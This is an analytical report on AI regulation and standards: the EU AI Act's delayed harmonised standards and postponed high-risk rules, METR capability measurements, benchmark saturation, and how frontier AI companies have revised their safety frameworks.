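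Where a simple sensor can detect the danger and stopping is safe, keeping a large network outside the safety function is the better choice until somebody finds another way to verify it. This sacrifices little, because the network can still do the useful work. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the views of panellists at an engineering congress, who likewise wanted to adapt proven methods such as hazard analysis to learned systems rather than discard them. Researchers are also trying to prove mathematically how a network will behave, and such proofs might eventually justify a less cautious rule.

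The case for keeping learned components out of monitors altogether is weaker. A neural network that can order a stop, but cannot cancel one ordered by the laser scanner, can catch hazards that the scanner misses without weakening the existing protection. The 2010 edition's clause on supervisory actions seems to allow something like this. The main risk is false alarms, since workers may disable a monitor that keeps stopping the robot for no reason, in the same way that many table saw users removed their blade guards.

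The old approach becomes a problem when no conventional sensor can do the job. Banning a learned obstacle detector from a train leaves the task to a driver, and no standard requires anyone to measure how often drivers miss obstacles. EASA accepts that some uses of AI can improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot, but insists that introducing AI must not lower the level of safety. Both positions are reasonable, and to apply them a regulator would need to compare the learned detector with the person or equipment it replaces, as well as with a SIL target.

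## The European AI Act and its missing standards

The European Union passed its AI law before anyone had written the standards companies were supposed to use to comply with it. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards in ten areas by April 2025. By late October 2026, only one standard had legal effect, and legislators had postponed the rules it supports until December 2027 at the earliest.

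### How the Act uses standards

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or because of its purpose, such as choosing job applicants, helping the police or running critical infrastructure. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

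The Act does not say what level of accuracy is appropriate. Since 1985, EU legislators have often limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to three recognised standards bodies. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

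A finished standard has no special legal force at first. Commission officials check it against the Act and the original request, and if they are satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority has to show that the system breaks the rules. Until the Commission publishes the reference, a provider that follows the same text has to persuade the authority that doing so is enough.

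Citation also makes a privately written standard part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *James Elliott* case in 2016. The European Commission must therefore closely monitor how the standards bodies work. In 2024 the court added that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read such standards. In a reply to an official inquiry in February 2026, the Commission argued that this ruling doesn't cover drafts and meeting minutes because an uncited standard has no legal effects. Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

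Providers may show that they comply without using harmonised standards. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, calls this more complex and costly, and gives the example of cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Until the EU harmonised the standards for those rules in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products. The AI Act has a similar rule that an independent body must assess systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features if there are no harmonised standards or official substitutes.

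### From the request to the first standard

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The AI Act appears in the Official Journal |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
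| October 2025 | They adopt exceptional measures to save time, and the first draft goes to public enquiry |
| July 2026 | They publish the first standard, EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

The August 2025 deadline was never realistic. The Commission set it only two months ahead, when none of the standards had yet gone to public enquiry, a stage that takes about 12 weeks. The draft of EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to reach that stage, on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286*.

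EN 18286 came out in July 2026 and has given a presumption of conformity since October, though sources disagree about when it was published. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The certification company SGS welcomed its publication on 22 July in *EN 18286* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* also announces it, without giving a date. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives October as the month of publication, but that is when the Commission cited the standard. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the Commission announced it five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión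 Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

Most of the time went into drafting. Of the 41 months between the request and the citation, 29 had passed before the enquiry began. The standard then took at most 38 weeks to reach publication, while ISO's rules allow 52 for the same steps. The Commission took about 12 more weeks to cite it.

EN 18286 describes how a provider should organise its work, including who is responsible for what, how staff manage changes to a system over its life and which records they keep. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The presumption doesn't extend to the Act's other requirements, so a company that sells hiring software could follow every clause of the standard and still have no agreed way to show that the software is accurate enough or that its training data are good enough.

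Those questions belong to the other standards, which European Parliament Research described as still under development in October 2026. They cover nine areas:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of data
- record keeping through logs
- information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment (how to check that a system meets the requirements)

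The logging standard, a joint project with ISO and IEC numbered 24970, was once ahead of the quality management standard, EN 18286. Smith noted in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the quality management draft had since overtaken it in progress towards enquiry.

Even the finished standard will be about 18 months old when companies first need it, because CEN and CENELEC settled its content by June 2026 and the earliest high-risk rules apply from December 2027. This matters less for a quality management standard, which describes a way of working, than it will for standards on accuracy or cybersecurity.

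### Why the standards are late

The Commission tried to save time by requesting the standards while legislators were still negotiating the Act. According to the European Commission's amended request, the 2023 request therefore covered the technical areas in the proposal. The final text appeared 14 months later, which left the committee nine months to match its drafts to the law before the first deadline in April 2025. The late text is a good explanation for missing that deadline, but it does not adequately explain why nine areas still had no finished standard in October 2026, more than two years after the Act's publication.

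The scope of the request explains more of the delay. Smith points out that the Commission asked for standards on subjects with no established state of the art, so the committee had to work out good practice as well as write it down. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, adds that earlier harmonised standards dealt mainly with product safety, while these also have to protect fundamental rights. A standard for lifts can specify the strength of a cable, but it is much harder to specify how far a hiring system's error rates may differ between men and women.

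The Commission's checks support this explanation. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. A committee normally settles such matters early, so the drafts were evidently far from finished.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation, might have provided a shortcut for quality management. The Commission rejected it because "risk" means something different there than in the Act. If a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to good customers, ISO/IEC 42001 covers the risk to the bank, such as lawsuits and a damaged reputation, whereas the Act covers the risk to the customers. The objection was sound, but it meant the committee had to write a new standard.

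Smith also blames limited resources. The committee may have lacked people with time to write, even though the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts on it in January 2025. CEN and CENELEC later gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of already active experts, which suggests that they saw the same problem. The EU has tried to help with funding, including over €7 million that the StandICT.eu programme has distributed to more than 900 European standards experts, or roughly €8,000 each, but that programme covers all of information technology.

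A large and varied committee also takes longer to agree. Smith describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and Simcoe's work on internet standards suggests that agreement is slower when many members have a commercial stake in the result. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for JTC 21, so the delay added by bargaining is unknown.

Older technologies provide a check on all these explanations. According to Smith, the revision of Europe's main cement standard has dragged on for over a decade, and standards for medical devices and machinery have also run late. Cement is not new, it does not raise questions of fundamental rights, and its standard did not depend on an unfinished AI law. The original timetable was probably the biggest mistake, because the European system is evidently slow even with a familiar material, and the Commission gave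 it less than two years to cover ten areas of a new technology.

### Who writes them

Lobbying is the most disputed explanation, partly because outsiders cannot see who takes part. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members or the minutes of its meetings, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Even on the committee's internal website, members can see only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

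Corporate Europe Observatory therefore did its own research and identified 143 participants. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16 per cent from academia and 9 per cent from civil society. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed out that there were more than 200 members in total, so Corporate Europe Observatory had identified at most about 70 per cent of them. If all the others worked outside industry, the corporate share could have been as low as 36 per cent. The Commission nonetheless acknowledged that industry made up the majority, and said that such technical work needs industry's knowledge.

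A year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts, citing a questionnaire from March 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory may have reached a different result because it classified people differently. It put consultancies with companies, while a self-employed consultant could count as an independent in the questionnaire. A questionnaire also misses anybody who does not answer. Nobody outside the committee can tell which result is more accurate without a public list of members and their clients.

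Neither count is much evidence of whether companies caused the delay. Experts draft the text, but national standards bodies vote on it. Companies also have reasons to want the standards soon, since they benefit from the presumption of conformity. But a company that does not want the rules at all could gain from delay, because missing standards were a strong argument for postponing the rules. The only standard finished so far came from a working group whose convenor represents small businesses. This makes it less likely that large technology companies controlled the whole process, though they may still have influenced particular drafts.

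In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and working documents, and the names of consultants' clients. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission replied that those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems. It also said that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The conflict-of-interest objection is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but it doesn't apply to publishing experts' affiliations, because a company's engineer can stay on the committee after the public learns who employs them.

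The court had ruled only on finished standards. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important questions remained about access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, published in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it and is working to involve more of civil society. But she also suggested several ways to open up the standards bodies' procedures, and her office announced these suggestions on 27 November in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

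Disclosure would not by itself balance the committee. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in all kinds of standards work. The consumer organisation, ANEC, receives about €1.37 million a year on average and has experts in every JTC 21 working group. The environmental organisation, ECOS, appears only to monitor the AI work. The Commission acknowledges in its reply that such groups still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

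### Skipping steps to save time

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the late AI standards. Normally, the committee revises a draft after the enquiry, and national bodies then hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two shortcuts. A small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. If a draft did well enough in the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

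The second shortcut could save several months. The vote on EN 18286 closed 32 weeks after its enquiry began. If the enquiry took the usual 12 weeks, the revision and vote took about 20. After two missed deadlines, the boards could reasonably argue that an imperfect standard in 2026 would be more useful to companies than a better one in 2027.

Under the shortcut, someone who finds a mistake during the enquiry may be unable to get it corrected before publication. Suppose a trade union points out that a draft on human oversight would let an employer count a manager who approves 500 automated decisions an hour as a human check. The committee could correct the text under the normal procedure, but under the shortcut the loophole stays in the published version if most national bodies approve the draft. When ISO skips its final vote, it does so only after the committee has considered the comments.

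The small drafting group is a related concern because the experts who were already active, though likely to be quick, are also those whose employers could afford to send them to years of meetings. CEN and CENELEC answered such worries by stressing that every draft would still go through an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. They said they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and others, and called the measures exceptional and temporary.

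The Commission's review is a further safeguard, since the Commission can refuse to cite a standard with a serious loophole. The shortcut seems acceptable only if the Commission actually uses that power and the next version follows quickly. CEN and CENELEC promised to start on the next version immediately after publication but set no date for finishing it. If the revision takes as long as the first edition did, the postponed comments will go unaddressed for years.

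EN 18286 seems to have had its formal vote after all, since a catalogue entry shows that one closed on 11 June 2026. The shortcut will therefore be tested on the remaining drafts. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to make the set available by the end of 2026.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Legislators responded to the missing standards by postponing the deadline for companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, is dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal. European Parliament Research gives 29 May, which cannot be right because Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, decided on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The regulation took effect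 on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Besides the missing standards, the regulation cites member states' slowness in setting up arrangements for assessing systems and the authorities that will supervise the rules. Together, according to the regulation, these gaps placed a heavier burden on companies than legislators had expected.

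The new dates hold whether or not the standards are ready. Suppose CEN and CENELEC publish the rest by the end of 2026 as planned, and the Commission takes 12 weeks to cite them, as it did with EN 18286. Companies would then have the full set in late March 2027, about eight months before the first rules apply. Each month of delay in the standards would leave companies one month less to prepare. Providers can wait for the final text and risk having to rush, or start early and risk building their procedures around a draft that later changes.

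If standards are late, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. This power resembles that of the neutral tie-breaker in Farrell and Simcoe's model. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use the power, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This decision protects the committee's work, but guidance gives companies less legal certainty than common specifications would. If the drafts are delayed again in 2027, the Commission will have little time left to write its own specifications.

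The postponement also lets more systems escape the rules. Under a grandfathering clause, a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards with no new requirements. A company that sells its hiring software to one customer in November 2027 could sell the same version to a hundred others in 2029. It would have to comply fully once it significantly changed the design.

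This exemption should fade quickly for software that providers often redesign. It will last longest for systems they leave unchanged, which gives them a reason to avoid changes, much as the FIPS 140 rules discourage changes to certified encryption modules. The clause makes sense for a machine with a fixed design, because retesting each identical unit would achieve nothing, but less sense for software used to judge people, whose accuracy may get worse as the world comes to differ from its training data.

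The regulation went further for industrial machinery and moved AI out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards bodies produce AI standards for that law, makers of machines such as robot arms can use the ones written for the AI Act.

Postponing the requirements was fair to companies, which could not easily comply with rules that nobody had yet explained. But job applicants and others whom these systems assess will wait up to 16 months longer for protection, though they did nothing to cause the delay. The requirements could have applied without harmonised standards, which were always voluntary, and authorities could have been lenient with companies that made an honest early attempt to comply. This would have been harder in countries that still had no authority in place.

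### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under a separate chapter of the Act. Harmonised standards could give their providers a presumption of conformity too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It relies instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in less than a year and the Commission published in July 2025. The chapter took effect on 2 August 2025, as planned, without harmonised standards.

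The Code is voluntary. A provider that signs it can rely on it to show that it meets the Act's obligations, while one that does not must show this another way. But the Code gives no presumption of conformity, so following it gives a company less legal protection than following a cited standard would. The 2026 regulation describes the legal effect of such codes as limited, and for that reason it removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal legal act. The Commission can now only assess whether they are adequate.

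The Code also covers what companies must do about "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale from the most capable models. Commitment 8, for example, asks each provider to assign four responsibilities:

- overseeing the company's handling of risk
- owning particular risks
- supporting and monitoring the work on them
- giving independent assurance that the system works

The company must describe this arrangement in its safety framework and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power.

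Such commitments are quick to write because they leave a lot open. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how providers should interpret Commitment 8 alone. It analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. A standards committee would normally have argued over that detail before publication. The Code was published without it, so companies had a usable text when the law took effect.

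The Act directs the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code as appropriate, particularly when new standards emerge. The Commission can therefore respond to a new capability without waiting for a five-year review, but the Act sets no fixed interval or deadline for reviewing the Code.

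## Company safety rules and tests for the most capable AI models

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, published its main safety policy in September 2023 and had revised it at least four times by February 2026. An ISO committee that started work in September 2023 would have until September 2026 to bring one draft to its final vote. Companies can therefore adjust their rules to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) far faster than a standards body can. They can also relax those rules when they choose, and the tests behind the rules can stop being useful within a year or two.

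### How fast the models are improving

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. A simple version of the curve is

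chance of success = *h*/(*h* + *t*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 12 hours, a model would complete about half of the 12-hour tasks and 80 per cent of the three-hour ones. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are. It does not describe how long the model works, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

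In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that month that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too cautious (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures using a new set of tasks that included much longer ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

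At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled a little less than twice a year, so it grew less than fourfold each year. If the faster rate continued for the 36 months that ISO allows for a draft, the horizon would double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold. EN 18286, the first European standard for the AI Act, will be about 18 months old when companies first need it, long enough for five doublings at the faster rate.

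The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers about 13 months of progress at the current rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that models have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

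METR's original tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since each is self-contained and has an answer that a computer can check. In November METR added tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

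Data from inside the companies suggest a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to models. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gave roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this difference may come from the choice of tasks, because METR writes its tasks for people who know nothing about the project, while a company's staff rely on knowledge that a model lacks.

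METR's faster trend is probably a fair guide to how quickly models will get better at attacking computer systems. An attack either works or fails, so developers can train models on it as they do on coding. The trend is a much worse guide to when a model could run a research programme by itself.

### Falling costs and missed forecasts

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the cost of reaching a given score on a test. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), it estimated that this cost has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. This 750-fold drop is far larger than the roughly 47-fold drop the average rate would give, so the cost trend varies a lot between tests. A cheap model that matches an older one on science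 questions may also be worse at work the test doesn't measure.

Falling costs limit what a company's own safety rules can achieve. A developer can put strict safeguards on its strongest model, but a year or two later a firm with no such rules may be able to offer similar abilities at a small fraction of the price.

AI has mostly progressed faster than forecasters expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. They reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters on the same panel expected METR's 80 per cent horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000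 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026.

Todd's scoring has some weaknesses. He graded his own forecasts, some of them informal, and many of the questions concerned test scores, which have risen faster than AI's effects on the economy. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have changed GDP or employment much. Not everyone guessed too low, either. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75 per cent in July.

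The direction of the error in a forecast matters more to people who write rules than its size. If a committee relies on typical expert forecasts to decide which capabilities its standard must cover, some of those capabilities will probably exist before the standard is finished.

### How tests wear out

A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. If the longest tasks in a suite take 30 hours, then by the simple curve above, a model with a horizon of 120 hours would complete 80 per cent of them, and one with a horizon of 240 hours would complete 89 per cent. If the suite has only ten such tasks, doubling the horizon would add about one success, which could easily be luck.

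METR ran into this problem in 2026, when its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated", and by May it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of curve also began to matter more. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. The new suite covers longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates, because paying people to spend weeks on a task is slow and expensive.

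Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, was meant to last longer than earlier tests. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools alone cannot explain a rise of that size. The exam already has a refined version with 1,000 questions.

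SWE-bench Verified failed for different reasons. It gives a model real bugs from public software projects and runs each project's own tests on the fix. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after people had checked 500 of the problems by hand. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct fixes. Scores could therefore be too high because models remembered the answers or too low because the tests were faulty.

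The benchmark was useful for about 18 months. If a standards committee had named it in a first draft and then taken the full 36 months that ISO allows, the published standard would have required a test that its sponsor had abandoned 18 months earlier. A committee can avoid this by leaving the test unnamed and requiring only that a company show its model lacks a dangerous ability, but the company then chooses the test.

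### When a safety threshold depends on a worn-out test

Companies mostly test models to rule out danger. If a model fails an easy version of a dangerous task, it almost certainly cannot do the real one, and the company can release it with ordinary safeguards. Once models pass every test, the company can no longer rule out the danger, but it has not shown that the danger exists, because the real task may still be far harder than the tests.

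Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports on the model's abilities and risks. One of the company's thresholds was whether a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for this, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, and the company concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

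The staff were probably right, and people who use a model every day know things about it that a test cannot measure. But a survey of 16 employees is weaker evidence than a failed test, because outsiders cannot repeat the survey and the respondents work for the company that wants to release the model.

A company can instead apply the stricter safeguards whenever it can no longer rule the danger out. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, when it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. This approach is safer, but it costs more, and the safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary. It also works only if the company knows how to provide them.

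Writing a harder test takes time, and outside testers have trouble keeping up. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, even with tests it has already built. In May 2026 it listed three recent models, each from a different company, for which it had not published a time horizon.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can also ask an outside body to certify its work under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard on managing AI within an organisation. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Auditors check that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, keeps records and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

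The auditors check how a company manages risk, not how its model behaves. If a chatbot sometimes gave users instructions for making a poison, an auditor would ask whether the company had considered this risk, decided what to do about it and followed that decision. The company could pass the audit even if the chatbot still occasionally gave the instructions, as long as its managers had recorded that they accepted the remaining risk.

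Unlike a FIPS 140 certificate, which covers one exact version of a module, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers no particular model. It therefore does not stop a company from changing its models, but a buyer also learns little from it about the model on sale.

The standard also predates most of the work on frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that ISO/IEC 42001 and a related risk management guide, ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow-purpose AI systems. The maker of a system that sorts job applications can list its intended uses and likely errors, but the maker of a general-purpose model cannot list everything that millions of users will try.

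Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore written their own frameworks. Each one lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold. OpenAI, for example, treats a model as "High" risk in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
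| Who writes the rules | An international committee | The company |
| Who checks compliance | An outside certifier | Mostly the company |
| What the rules cover | How an organisation manages AI | What particular models can do |
| What leads to stricter safeguards | The organisation's own risk assessment | A model reaching a set threshold |
| Time between versions | Years | Months |

The two could complement each other, since an auditor could check whether a company had followed its own framework. But the auditor would have to accept the thresholds the company had chosen.

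### How the companies have changed their rules

The table lists the main versions of the three frameworks from September 2023 to February 2026.

| Date | Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First version, with a promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, trial version | First version, with four categories of risk | |
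| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | First version | |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Tied capability thresholds more clearly to safeguards | Allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Recommended security levels and a plan for deceptive models | |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | A further threshold for weapons | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Internal reports on whether safeguards are sufficient | Dropped persuasion as a category; allowed lower safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them |
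| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | | Narrowed the protection it required against theft by its own staff |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | A threshold for harmful manipulation, and reviews of some internal uses | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Regular public risk reports and a safety roadmap | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do |

Many of these changes improved the frameworks. The early versions were short and vague, and a company could hardly have written detailed safeguards in 2023 for models that nobody had built. Anthropic also revised its rules about every seven months on average. By the formula for a rule's age, their content was therefore less than four months old on a typical day, not counting the time it took to write each version.

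The companies gave reasons for loosening their rules. Anthropic said that testing every three months led to rushed, lower-quality work. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for how models behave. Its clause on rivals let it lower its safeguards only if it confirmed that the risks had changed, said publicly that it was making the adjustment, and kept its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

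The timing of Anthropic's change in May 2025 is harder to defend. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level of security, the company narrowed the security requirement to exempt employees who already had access to the systems that handle the model. Anthropic may well have been right that few organisations could stop them. But a company that discovers shortly before a release that it cannot meet a requirement has an obvious motive to decide that the requirement was badly written. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company changed the requirement because it was flawed or because the company could not meet it. Under an ISO standard, the company would have had to meet the requirement, ask an assessor to accept a justification, or wait for the next edition.

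Version 3.0 made the largest change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but the new version promises a delay only if Anthropic believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that the tests were too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not taken the action it had hoped for.

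The argument about competitors is serious. Like the firms in Farrell and Saloner's model, each company might prefer that all adopt costly safeguards together, yet lose by going first. But if every company may lower its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful company can end up setting the level for all. A promise that holds only while competitors behave well is also weakest in a close race, when developers are most tempted to take risks. Anthropic's reports do not stop a release, but they may partly make up for this weakness by letting outsiders read about the risks and criticise them.

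The companies write, carry out and enforce the rules that are supposed to restrain them, an arrangement that Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare with Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They also worry that each model released without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter rules for the next. Sir Alfred Chalmers similarly defended the old lifeboat scale by pointing to the past safety record of passenger ships.

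Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot show how often self-regulation fails, because they chose three cases that ended in disaster or near-disaster. Their remedy is sensible even if self-regulation rarely fails. They want developers to produce new evidence of safety for each generation of models, whatever happened with the last one, and safety staff to have the authority to delay a release without approval from the managers trying to ship it.

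Company rules are no longer entirely voluntary. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, for instance, must have a safety framework, but they still choose most of the thresholds and tests in it.

### Practices with no agreed standard

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a separate category of severe risk, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. The companies disagreed about which risks belonged in these categories, even though they had access to the same published research and sold similar products. No standards body had settled which capabilities a developer must test for.

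Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the research on five stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and found unsolved problems at every stage. Developers have no mature method for anticipating how people might misuse a general-purpose model, partly because its abilities depend on the instructions and tools that users give it. Most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses. Companies also differ in whether they publish system cards and what they put in them, so a buyer often cannot compare two models.

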